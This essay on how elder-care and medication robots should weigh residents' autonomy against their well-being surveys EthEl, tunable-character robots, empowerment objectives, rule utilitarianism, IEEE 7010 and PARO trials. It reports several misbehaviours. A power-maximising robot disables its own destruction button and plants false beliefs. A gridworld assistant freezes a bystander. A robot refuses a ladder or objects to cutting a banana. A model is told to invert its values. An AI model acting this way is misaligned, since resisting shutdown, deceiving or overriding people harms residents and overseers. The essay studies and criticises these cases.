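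### Part of well-being, means to it, or limit on pursuing it

A robot could respect a person's refusal because deciding for themselves is good for them, because they are probably right, or because the robot has no right to overrule them, and each reason leads to a different program.

On the objective-list and eudaimonic accounts, autonomy can be part of well-being. The robot would then give it points like any other part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking her tablets this week adds 5 points to a woman's well-being and being pressed into it takes away 3. Pressing her would still leave her 2 points better off.

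Autonomy can also be a means to well-being. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) call the ability to pursue diverse goals "essential for wellbeing". People also know things about themselves that a robot can't detect, such as how bad their dizziness is. Suppose a resident refuses her tablets, and there is a 60% chance that she is right and they would lower her well-being by 5 points, and a 40% chance that they would raise it by 5. The expected value of pressing her to take them is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, even before counting any annoyance, so the robot should leave her alone. But this reason for deferring to her weakens as the robot's predictions get better. If the chance that she is right were only 10%, the expected value of pressing her would be +4.

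If autonomy is a limit, the robot may not override her even when doing so is estimated to do her more good, counting the value of deciding for herself. Designers then have to specify which choices the limit protects. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress require a decision to be intentional, to rest on enough understanding, and to be reasonably free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain, irrational fear and the effects of medication. A robot that applied the last condition strictly would hardly ever accept a refusal. For example, the resident's dizziness is an effect of her medication, but it is also a good reason to refuse more of it.

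### EthEl

EthEl, the Andersons' medication-reminding robot, is based on Ross's theory. Its three duties are to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. Each possible action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

The Andersons used a program to learn from examples how to balance the duties, rather than choosing weights themselves. The examples came from a dilemma in medical ethics, in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. On their scale the dilemma has 18 possible cases. They gave the program the right answers to four of them, and the same four with the answers reversed as examples of mistakes. The program began with the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other, and narrowed it until it fitted the examples. The result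 was the principle that a health worker should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to prevent harm, or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

This principle gave the right answers in the other 14 cases. But the Andersons took the right answers from one book's discussion of similar cases and assumed that medical ethicists agreed with it. The test therefore shows that a program can recover the principle behind a set of verdicts from a few of them, but not that the verdicts were correct.

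EthEl applies the principle to reminders. A doctor enters when the dose is due, the most harm missing it could do, the most good taking it could do, and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur or that good to be lost. The scores for harm, good and autonomy, listed here in that order, change as the hours pass. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock describe a patient called Edith who is an hour late for her dose. A reminder scores (0, 0, −1) and no reminder scores (0, 0, +2), so EthEl waits. Later, a reminder scores (1, 1, −1), then (2, 2, −1), and EthEl reminds her.

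Lucas and Comstock add up the three numbers for each action, so a point of harm matters as much as a point of lost benefit. The Andersons' program instead subtracts one action's scores from the other's and checks whether the differences reach the minimums it learned. Under the learned principle, slight harm justifies a challenge but a slight loss of benefit does not. EthEl would therefore challenge a patient who skips a tablet that prevents a mild rash, but not one who skips a vitamin that might make her slightly fitter.

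If Edith keeps refusing, EthEl notifies the doctor only when she could be harmed or could lose considerable benefit. To simplify, suppose that the harm score rises steadily to 2 and that EthEl notifies the doctor when it reaches 1. If the full harm from missing a drug takes eight hours to develop, refusing an eight o'clock dose would lead to a message at noon. If it takes four days, EthEl would wait two days. The Andersons put the principle into a Nao humanoid robot, which could find the patient, bring the medicine and email the doctor.

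The Scientific American account of EthEl assumes that the patient is a competent adult, and states the principle without the condition that the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous. This omission changes EthEl's paternalism from soft to hard. The robot would report the resident as soon as the harm was great enough, even if she had made an informed refusal that the condition would have required it to accept. One defense of the change is that a robot is bad at judging whether a decision is autonomous, and an email passes the question to someone who is better at it. But the resident would still have to explain herself to her doctor every time.

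The Andersons continued this work with Vincent Berenz in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2017). Their table of seven duties scores respect for autonomy at 0 for a reminder, −1 for a warning and −2 for notifying someone. The order is sensible, but in Edith's case a reminder scored −1. The researchers did not get either score for a reminder by measuring how much people mind being reminded.

### Whose verdicts?

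Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) defend their reliance on ethicists by saying that we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how people should treat one another. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) doubts that it is clear what makes someone an expert in ethics, and argues that people in a liberal democracy have a right to their own view of what is good. She also finds EthEl's three duties too coarse, because they don't distinguish physical health from mental well-being and they leave out dignity and privacy. The learned rule also stays the same for everyone, whatever the person being cared for values.

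Her criticism applies even when the experts are right about most people. Two residents may face the same risk from a missed dose, but one may welcome a robot's nagging while the other finds it humiliating. EthEl would treat them the same way, because the doctor enters information only about the drug.

### A simulated robot with four characters

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a medication robot whose balance between well-being and autonomy can be adjusted. A resident snoozes a reminder, then acknowledges it, but does not take the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker at once, remind the resident again, or record the missed dose in a log that a care worker reads several times a week.

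Each option gets two scores. For autonomy they are fixed:

- 1 for obeying an instruction
- 0.5 for only recording a missed dose
- 0 if the resident has given no instruction
- −0.1 × f for the follow-up reminder numbered f
- −0.7 for disobeying or reporting
- −1 for physically restraining the resident.

On this scale, the seventh follow-up reminder is as bad as a report to the care worker. The +0.5 for recording makes sense only if the resident meant to skip the dose. If he forgot, he made no decision for the robot to respect, and he goes without his medicine.

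The well-being score comes from a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve, which here starts at −1. Its shape α and its scale β are

α = 1.325ε² − 9.475ε + 18.15

β = e^(−2.65 − d/2) + 0.01

where ε is the medicine's impact (1 for a painkiller, 2 for blood-pressure medicine, 3 for insulin) and d is the number of doses missed in a row. The score is the position of the curve's peak, −1 + (α − 1)β.

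For a resident with no earlier missed doses, recording counts today's dose as missed, so d is 1 and β is about 0.053. For insulin, α is 1.65, which gives −1 + 0.65 × 0.053 = −0.97. For a painkiller, α is 10, which gives −1 + 9 × 0.053 = −0.52. Reporting has the same values, but positive. The program searches for the peak in steps of 0.05, so its values may differ slightly from these. The table adds well-being and autonomy with equal weight and shows the better option in bold.

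| Missed dose | Record | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | −0.97 + 0.5 = −0.47 | 0.97 − 0.7 = **0.27** |
| Blood-pressure medicine | −0.82 + 0.5 = −0.32 | 0.82 − 0.7 = **0.12** |
| Painkiller | −0.52 + 0.5 = **−0.02** | 0.52 − 0.7 = −0.18 |

This sum is an illustration, because Ramanayake and Nallur's robot doesn't choose by adding the scores. They also chose the well-being curve so that scores fall as the impact and the number of missed doses rise, and did not fit it to patient data. The positive score for reporting assumes that the care worker always succeeds. If a resident has already missed two painkillers, recording a third missed dose scores −0.77 for well-being, so the sum would favor reporting it instead, even though the resident may have skipped all three because they weren't in pain.

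The robot decides in three steps. It first checks each option against two rules: obey the resident, and report a dose that he has acknowledged but not taken. It then looks up the three most similar cases in a collection judged by a care practitioner with more than ten years' experience. If the rules and the practitioner's verdicts agree about an option, the robot follows them. If they disagree, the robot decides according to its "character".

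The robot's character consists of three settings: concern with autonomy, concern with well-being and willingness to take risks. If the setting for autonomy or well-being is C, the robot may reject an option whose score for that value is below (C − 10)/10. A robot with well-being set at 8 could reject anything below −0.2, while a robot with well-being set at 3 would tolerate scores down to −0.7. The robot may bend a rule for the sake of a value only if the option also scores high enough on that value. The risk limit for a setting of R is (e^(R/4.17) − 1)/10, which rises slowly at first. A setting of 5 allows a risk of 0.23, and a setting of 10 allows about 1.

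Ramanayake and Nallur gave four characters the same six cases. The resident never took the medicine in any of them.

| Medicine, earlier missed doses | Autonomy, cautious | Autonomy, bold | Moderate | Well-being, bold | Practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, 0 | Keeps reminding | Records | Records | Reminds, then reports | Record |
| Blood pressure, 0 | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reports at once | Report later |
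| Insulin, 0 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Report at once |
| Painkiller, 2 | Keeps reminding | Records | Keeps reminding | Reports at once | Record |
| Blood pressure, 2 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Report at once |
| Insulin, 2 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Report at once |

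The robot's character makes no difference in three of the six cases, because the robot should report according to both the rules and the practitioner. With painkillers, character makes a large and sometimes unexpected difference. The cautious robot is supposed to favour autonomy, but it treats recording as too risky, so it reminds the resident repeatedly. Many people would rather have the robot send one message to a care worker than put up with repeated reminders.

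Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). All 48 ratings were 3 or higher except one, a 2 for the moderate robot when it kept reminding a resident who had already missed two painkillers. The average ratings were 3.9 for the cautious robot, 4.3 for the bold one that favours autonomy, 4.0 for the moderate one and 4.3 for the one that favours well-being.

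These ratings are weak evidence about when a choice should prevail, because Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account. After two missed doses of blood-pressure medicine, all four robots immediately reported the lapse, but one ethicist rated them 3, 3, 4 and 5. The ethicist had expected the two robots that favour autonomy to act more in character, even against the practitioner's verdict. The ratings therefore partly measure consistency, and a robot that was consistently far too controlling might still score well.

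### Who sets the balance?

Ramanayake and Nallur expect care facilities to choose a character for their robots. That makes a robot easy to adapt to local expectations, but the resident's say over her own medicine then depends on a setting someone else controls. A facility that worries about being sued has a reason to make that setting favour her well-being over her choice.

Misselhorn would let each person set the balance between their own choice and their estimated good. In her design, researchers first interview older people to find out which values matter to them in care. They then write scenarios in which those values conflict, for example over how soon the robot should intervene if someone hasn't moved for a while, or whether it should send medical data to a hospital all the time. During a training phase, each user chooses between options in these scenarios, and the robot builds a profile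 of that user's values. It keeps adjusting the profile as the user comments on its decisions. Nobody had built such a system when she wrote.

Asking people directly still leaves some difficulties. Misselhorn mentions old people who feel useless and don't think they deserve certain kinds of care, and suggests discussing such views with them in interviews or focus groups instead of letting experts overrule them. A profile can also conflict with a later choice. In January the resident may tell the robot to keep reminding her to take her tablets however much she grumbles, then tell it to stop on a dizzy morning in March. If she has learned something since January, such as how the tablets make her feel, the later instruction should carry more weight. If she is only cross, following the earlier one is hardly paternalistic, as long as she can cancel the arrangement when she is calm.

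### Capabilities

Designers could instead stop estimating how well a person is doing and have the robot promote what Sen calls capabilities, the things a person is able to do and be. Sen pointed out that a fasting man and a starving man may eat equally little, but the fasting man could eat. Similarly, the resident has the capability to control her blood pressure if her pill box is full and within reach and she understands what the tablets do. A robot with this aim would refill the box, answer her questions and let her decide whether to take the tablets.

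Martha Nussbaum developed the approach into a list of capabilities that people need for well-being and are morally entitled to. According to Misselhorn, who bases her design on it, the list includes life, bodily health and integrity, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. The list helps with adapted desires because the woman who broke her hip and no longer wants to go to the park still lacks the ability to go. The robot should make the trip possible whether or not she asks for it, and let her decide whether to go.

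The approach works less well when using one capability destroys others. The resident exercises her freedom by refusing the tablets, but a stroke could take away her speech and her ability to live alone. A robot that aims to protect all her capabilities has to weigh her freedom today against her freedom next year, which is close to the original question of choice against estimated good. Nussbaum lists the capabilities but doesn't assign weights to them. Misselhorn notes that people weigh them differently at different ages, and she would again ask the person.

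### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of a person's options that needs no list. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It states, in bits, how far an agent's actions can determine its future situation:

E = max I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) × P(s′ | a) × log₂ [P(s′ | a) / P(s′)]

Here a is an action, s′ is the situation that follows, and the sum covers every pair of the two. I is the mutual information, which is how much one learns about the resulting situation from knowing the agent's action. The maximum is over every probability distribution p(a) the agent might use to choose its actions.

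If the resident stands in a hall with four doors and each reliably leads to a different room, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With sixteen such doors, it is 4 bits. If the robot locked half of them, it would fall to 3 bits. If the room she reached were random whichever door she chose, her empowerment would be 0, even though she could end up in any of the rooms.

A robot can compute a person's empowerment, or control over what happens, without knowing what she wants, at least in a small world. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed increasing empowerment as an alternative to guessing people's goals, which is hard when there are many possibilities. They compared the two methods and described situations in which increasing empowerment worked but guessing failed, because the goal was ambiguous or the robot was considering the wrong set of goals. Exact empowerment takes too long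 to compute in continuous settings, so they used a quicker substitute. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) continued this line of work, but its experiments used simulated people. It also acknowledges that someone could reverse the sign of the objective to make a machine that minimises a person's empowerment, much as changing one line made the shell-game robot aggressive.

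A measure that ignores what people want has an advantage over user ratings, because a robot can't raise its score by making the resident easier to please.

### Helping one person at another's expense

These methods usually consider a single person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. It simulated a user and a bystander who each walk to targets on a five-by-five grid with boxes and walls in the way. A target moves when its owner reaches it. The researchers trained an assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's current goal. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

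They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

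In some layouts the assistant ended up on the bystander's target. In others it left a bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never needed to go there. The assistant that inferred goals used its power to freeze the bystander whenever he came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated his movements as interference. The assistant that maximised empowerment already planned for a bystander who moved at random, so it had less reason to stop him. Their definition counts any loss of control, however small, so the percentages measure how often bystanders lost control, not how much they lost.

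A home robot might do the same by moving a flatmate's walking frame out of the resident's path and leaving the flatmate stuck in a chair. Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer targets.

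### Maximising human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure for whole populations. They replace channel capacity, the quantity in Klyubin's formula, with a count of the goals that a person can reach. For each possible goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would reach it if she had it, with a discount for delay. Her power in bits is

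I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

If she can choose any of k goals and be sure of reaching it, this is log₂ k, as with the doors. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable results. A choice between two certain results gives log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results each reachable with probability ½, gives log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that strongly protects those with least power. In a version with one of its settings at 1, it is

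P = −log₂ (2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …)

If X and Y have 1 bit each, P is −log₂ (½ + ½) = 0. If X drops to 0 bits, P falls below 0 however much power Y gains, so no benefit to Y can justify taking away X's last choice. The full objective also covers future times and uncertain outcomes. The robot maximises it "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always the best one, in case the measure is wrong.

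They then work out how such a robot would behave in simple situations. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and delay matters little, the robot would ask them to confirm an order by repeating it once before it obeys. It would also make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. These behaviors are useful in a care robot, but so far they follow from toy models, not from experiments with people.

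Other results are less welcome. The robot would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it believed they probably would not use them that way, so it might refuse the resident a ladder to preserve her future power. In most versions of another model, it lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when accurate ones would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge these effects but are not sure they are undesirable, since they occur only when total human power rises. In a home, they are plainly undesirable. If the resident wants to get rid of the robot for good, its estimate of how many options she would lose is no reason to stop her.

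### Options are not welfare

That example points to a general objection to empowerment and similar measures. They count a person's options but leave out which options she has and what comes of using them, and people care about both. The resident scores 4 bits if she can reach sixteen empty rooms, but only 2 if she can reach four rooms and her sister is in one of them. Her dizziness doesn't lower the score unless it prevents her from going somewhere.

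Many good choices limit a person's capacity to pursue other goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. If the resident decided to move into her sister's small flat, a robot that maximised her options would have a reason to obstruct the move. It would also have a reason to press her to take the tablets, because a stroke would leave her with far fewer options. In either case, the robot would still be overriding her choice to preserve options she might never want.

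Giving a person more choice can make her less likely to get what she wants. Heitzig and Potham's robot takes account of people's mistakes, so it limits how many options it offers. Suppose a resident picks the breakfast dish she wants about 7.4 times as often as any other particular dish. By their formula, the robot should offer her about six dishes, which count as 1.1 bits of power, but she would then get the one she wanted only 60% of the time. With two dishes, which count as 0.6 bits, she would get it 88% of the time. If she only ever wants porridge or toast, a robot that knew this would serve her better by offering just those.

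Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight. This would solve the problem with the breakfast menu, but the robot would again be estimating what she wants, and the measure would protect her less against a robot that changes her preferences to suit itself.

The count may be more useful as a floor than as a goal. The robot could use its best estimate of the resident's good to decide what to suggest, but not be allowed to lock a door, hide the telephone or do anything else that leaves her with fewer options than she would have without the robot. Heitzig and Potham mention constraints of this kind and warn that some of them may be impossible to satisfy. This floor would not stop the robot from telling the nurse about every skipped tablet, because a report does not reduce the resident's options. Whether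 the robot tells the nurse should depend on what the resident agreed to when it moved in.

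## Should well-being guide each action or the design as a whole?

An agreement about what the robot will report is a rule. Once the resident has accepted it, the robot no longer has to work out whether reporting a particular missed dose would make her better off. Its makers could extend this approach to all its behaviour, so that it followed written rules or a policy learned in training and never estimated anyone's well-being. They would make those estimates themselves, by comparing how people fare with different versions of the robot, and install the version that leaves people best off.

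Using well-being to judge the design as a whole makes the measurements easier. A robot with one resident cannot detect a habit that changes life satisfaction by 0.2 points, but a company with 3,200 willing customers can, by giving half of them robots with the habit and half robots without it. The drawback is that a robot following a good rule will sometimes choose an action that is worse for the resident than another it could have taken.

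### Rule utilitarianism and Hare's two levels

Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that would produce the most well-being if people generally accepted them. On this view, the rule "never interrupt a telephone call" could bind the robot even on a morning when interrupting would do slightly more good. Act utilitarians would say the robot was wrong to stay silent then, though they might still recommend the rule as a way to make decisions.

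The English philosopher R. M. Hare combined the two approaches in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the critical level, someone with full information and unlimited time works out which act has the best consequences. At the intuitive level, where people spend most of their lives, they follow fairly simple rules, learned so well that breaking them feels wrong. People use critical thinking to select these rules and resolve conflicts between them. The division suits robots because their makers can do the critical thinking during design and leave the robot to follow the rules.

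Lucas and Comstock use Hare's theory differently in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* Their imagined robot, HedonMed, does both kinds of thinking. If it predicts that it cannot finish a calculation in time, it follows a rule, but it keeps calculating and drops the rule once it has an answer. Their example of why rules are needed is a hospice patient who is considering morphine. A relative objects that it will dull her mind and set a bad example, while others reply that it works well and that addiction hardly matters so close to death. Until the facts are clearer, the patient can reasonably follow a rule such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes".

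HedonMed's rules protect it only when it lacks time or information, while Hare's rules also protect people against their own mistakes. The philosopher Gary Varner, whom Lucas and Comstock quote, compares such rules to the instrument landing system that guides a pilot who cannot see the runway. He adds that people who have learned the rules properly hesitate to break them even when clear critical thinking favours doing so. Once HedonMed has finished its calculation, it breaks a rule whenever the result favours doing so. If one of its utilities were wrong, it would drop a good rule in favour of the wrong answer.

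### Rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected in 1956 that keeping a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good is mere "rule worship". Suppose the resident is on the phone to her sister and absent-mindedly reaches for a second tablet. It would be absurd for the robot to stay silent because of its rule about telephone calls, since the rule exists only for her benefit.

The makers could add an exception for double doses, but there will always be another case that needs one. David Lyons argued in 1965 that if rule utilitarians add an exception wherever breaking a rule would do more good, their rules will require the same acts as act utilitarianism. To avoid this, they need a reason to stop adding exceptions. One reason is that people find long, complicated codes hard to learn. Hooker considers the effort of teaching a code to each new generation when he judges it, and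 allows for emergencies with a general rule to prevent disasters.

A robot can store thousands of exceptions at almost no cost, so the difficulty of learning them matters less. It still has to recognise when an exception applies. Suppose the resident is on the phone at eight on 100 mornings. On 5 of them, interrupting would make her 20 points better off, and on the other 95 it would make her 3 points worse off. These figures and the error rates are invented. A robot that calculates each morning notices 4 of the 5 urgent cases but wrongly detects urgency on 30% of the ordinary mornings. Compared with a robot that never interrupts, its effect on her well-being is

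4 × 20 − 0.3 × 95 × 3 = 80 − 85.5 = −5.5

so she is better off with the simple rule, even though it gives the wrong answer on 5 mornings. If the robot's rate of false alarms fell below about 28%, she would be better off with the robot that calculates. Smart's objection applies to someone who knows that breaking the rule would do more good, and a robot may only believe it. Its makers can measure how often such beliefs are right, and allow an exception when the robot recognises it reliably. They could probably allow the one for double doses.

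Rules also let people rely on the robot's promises. A robot that judged each report to the nurse separately could easily overlook the distrust that broken promises cause, because no single report causes much.

Even an act utilitarian can defend installing a rule. The makers' decision to install it is itself an act, and it is right if no other design they could have chosen would leave people better off. The makers would deserve Smart's criticism if they learned that their rule regularly harmed residents and kept it anyway. Judging the design as a whole therefore requires them to keep checking how people fare after the robot goes on sale.

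### IEEE 7010 step by step

IEEE 7010-2020, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), sets out a procedure for such checks. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the group that wrote it, describe it in their paper *IEEE 7010* as the first international standard for assessing how AI affects well-being. It covers twelve domains: affect (feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work.

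The makers of the medication robot would go through five activities:

1. **Analysis and consultation.** They describe what the robot does, what need it meets, who will use it, whom else it might affect, and what good or harm is likely. They then interview those people, who include the sister and the nurse as well as the resident.
2. **Choosing indicators.** They build a dashboard of measures, preferably from established surveys. For each one they record the source, the reason for choosing it, its domain and any changes they made to it. They might choose life satisfaction, time spent with friends, and the nurse's workload.
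3. **Collecting data.** They plan whom to ask, how and how often. They take a baseline before people start using the robot, both from future users and from similar people who won't have one, and then repeat the measurements.
4. **Analysis and improvement.** They look for changes from the baseline and differences between the groups, and use what they find to improve the robot.
5. **Iteration.** They revise the indicators and the plan, and repeat the process for as long as people use the robot.

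A comparison group can reverse the result. Suppose users' average life satisfaction falls from 6.9 to 6.8 in a year, which makes the robot look slightly harmful. If the average among similar people without robots falls from 6.9 to 6.5 because they are growing older and frailer, the estimated effect of the robot is (6.8 − 6.9) − (6.5 − 6.9) = +0.3 points. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the robots. They might not have if, for example, robots mostly go to people whose children visit often. Choosing at random who gets a robot first would solve this problem, but collecting a baseline from similar people does not require randomization.

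Schiff and colleagues admit that it is hard to attribute changes to a particular product, but say this is a reason to refine the assessment rather than abandon it. They also see a possible conflict between measuring people's well-being and protecting their privacy. The standard does not prescribe everything a company should do with its results. If residents become healthier but see less of their friends, the makers still have to decide how much each change matters. The procedure is a "recommended practice", so it is voluntary and less strict than IEEE's full standards.

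When Schiff and colleagues wrote their article, there were no examples of anyone using the procedure. They illustrate it with a sample dashboard for self-driving cars, and the annexes describe hypothetical organisations. The medication robot's makers could use it to decide what to track, but the article contains no evidence that companies following the procedure produce better robots.

### Trials of PARO

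Researchers have used people's well-being to test some robots. PARO, a robot seal for people with dementia, moves its head and flippers and responds to touch and voices. In a cluster-randomised trial of 415 people with dementia, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) assigned each of 28 Australian care homes to one of three groups. Residents in the first group had PARO to themselves for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. The second group had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the third had their usual care. The researchers filmed the residents and coded their behaviour, making the last recordings five weeks after the sessions ended.

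In the recordings, residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. The working seal did better than the switched-off one only at engaging residents, who looked at it and talked to it more. If the makers cared only about pleasure and agitation, this trial would give them little reason to prefer a robot to a much cheaper soft toy. Calculating the robot's best action at every moment could not reveal that a toy would do nearly as well.

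Some of the residents also wore armbands that recorded their movement. The review *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* gives daytime results for 175 of them and reports larger decreases in steps and physical activity with PARO. Fewer steps could mean that residents were less restless or that they got less exercise. The makers would need to know which before counting the result as a benefit.

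*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026) compared one PARO session a week with three. For a month, 85 people with dementia in six facilities used the robotic seal without health professionals leading the sessions. On a questionnaire about symptoms and the strain they cause, carers' burden was 3.29 points lower with three sessions a week (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26 points lower). Symptom severity was 1.98 points lower (4.10 lower to 0.15 higher), so the trial did not clearly show that residents' symptoms improved.

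The trial was small, and randomising whole facilities made it less informative than the number of residents suggests. People in one facility share staff and routines, so their results tend to be alike. To allow for this, statisticians divide the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each facility and ρ is the similarity between them, from 0 to 1. With about 14 people in each facility and an illustrative ρ of 0.05, 85 people provide as much information as about 51 whom researchers had randomised individually. Every group had PARO, so the trial cannot show whether residents would have been worse off without it. Still, the result for carers matters if the makers count their well-being too.

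PARO may suit some residents better than others. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a ten-week study that found people with milder dementia and less agitation gained more, and that recommended PARO only for those with low to moderate agitation. In another study, people with severe dementia who joined PARO groups led by trained nurses had a stable quality of life and took less psychotropic medication. A care home could therefore do better with a rule based on residents' symptoms and who leads the sessions than with one schedule for everyone. These trials can't settle whether comfort counts if it depends on believing that the seal is alive.

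### Robot coaches

Other researchers have built robots that lead people through exercises from positive psychology, such as noticing things to be grateful for. Sooyeon Jeong and colleagues (2020) put a small talking robot called Jibo in the rooms of 35 American college students for seven sessions. The students' mood and their scores on Ryff's well-being questionnaire improved. But the study had no comparison group without the robot, so something else, such as the end of a stressful week, might have caused the improvement.

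Jeong and colleagues (2023) then compared three versions of a robot with 70 people over eight weeks. The first offered only the skills of an ordinary digital assistant, the second added positive psychology exercises in the style of a coach, and the third gave the same exercises as a supportive companion. The companion version was the most effective at improving well-being and building a good working relationship. A manufacturer would need to run a similar comparison to choose a manner for its robots. However, eight weeks may be too short to show whether a companion robot eventually takes the place of human friends.

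Micol Spitale, Minja Axelsson and Hatice Gunes (2023) tested robot coaches with 26 employees of a technology company. Each did one exercise a week for four weeks with either QTrobot, which looks like a small person, or Misty, which looks more like a toy. People liked Misty better and felt more connected to it. As with chatbots, this preference does not show that Misty did them more good.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Duration | Main result |
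|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARO, 2017 | 415 | Switched-off seal; usual care | 10 weeks, follow-up at week 15 | More pleasure and less agitation than usual care on video; only engagement better than the switched-off seal |
| PARO, 2026 | 85 | Three sessions a week against one | 1 month | Less burden on carers; no clear change in symptoms |
| Jibo, 2020 | 35 | Before and after | 7 sessions | Higher well-being and better mood |
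| Robot companion, 2023 | 70 | Assistant; coach | 8 weeks | Most improvement with the companion |
| Workplace coach, 2023 | 26 | Two robot bodies | 4 weeks | More connection with the toy-like robot |

### Written rules for robots

Robot seals and coaches do only a few things, so researchers can test most of their behaviour, but a robot run by a large AI model can attempt far more. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one such system at Google DeepMind. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 handles conversation, monitors the room and plans the steps of a task. It passes each step to another model, which turns images and words into movements, and it tracks progress until the task is complete.

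Developers can guide such a model with rules in plain English. DeepMind's *AutoRT* (2024) gave robots a "constitution" that combined foundational rules inspired by Asimov's laws, safety rules about tasks to avoid, and rules about the limits of the robot's body, such as how much it could carry. An optional guidance rule could add a human's command.

Researchers at the company later automated the writing. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, started from ordinary photographs of homes and offices:

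1. A model suggests a dangerous addition to the scene, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator adds it.
2. The model describes situations that the new image could show, with instructions that would lead to good or bad results, and writes rules to prevent the bad ones.
3. A program combines the rules, adding each one only if the list does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.
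4. A model invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer, and amends the rule to handle it. It can repeat this many times.

One of the resulting constitutions begins by prioritizing the safety and well-being of humans and other living beings. It also includes rules to offer reminders when appropriate, avoid causing distress, report concerns to the appropriate people, and respect privacy. These principles are reasonable for the medication robot, but they hardly narrow its choices. They do not settle whether eight o'clock is an appropriate time if the resident is on the phone, or whether a skipped tablet is a concern to report or a private matter. The model still has to decide, so a rule that mentions well-being can require the same case-by-case judgements that rules were meant to avoid.

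Sermanet and colleagues tested how much different constitutions depended on the model's own judgement. They told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still obey its constitution. The table shows how often the model's verdicts on whether an instruction was undesirable matched people's.

| Constitution | Normal model | Model with reversed values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
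| Be like a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The model without a constitution answered a slightly different question, so the comparison with the first row isn't exact. General advice worked well when the model had good values, but detailed rules were more useful when it didn't, because a model can check whether a robot has left a fenced area without a standard for what is good for anyone.

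The amendments resemble the exceptions in Lyons's argument, and they did not always help. Five rounds of amendment raised the normal score of one set of 32 rules from 79.1% to 86.7%, but ten rounds lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 85.1% to 81.5%. The 128 amended rules run to about 298,000 characters, too long for most people to check. Even a simple rule can give the wrong result, as when a live version of the system objected to cutting a banana because the banana was fragile. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that robots need common sense to interpret rules, and that people should review and adapt each constitution to its setting. They also warn that a goal such as maximising the benefit to humanity could needlessly harm individuals.

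### What the safety tests measure

DeepMind's later tests focus on physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 tests. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), one part tests whether models understand how likely and how severe an injury is. Another gives the model physical limits, such as 10 kg for each arm, and has it point to the objects it may lift. In the third, the model watches a video of an accident and picks the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. *ARC* (2026) reports that every major model, including GPT-5, broke such physical constraints at least 30% of the time.

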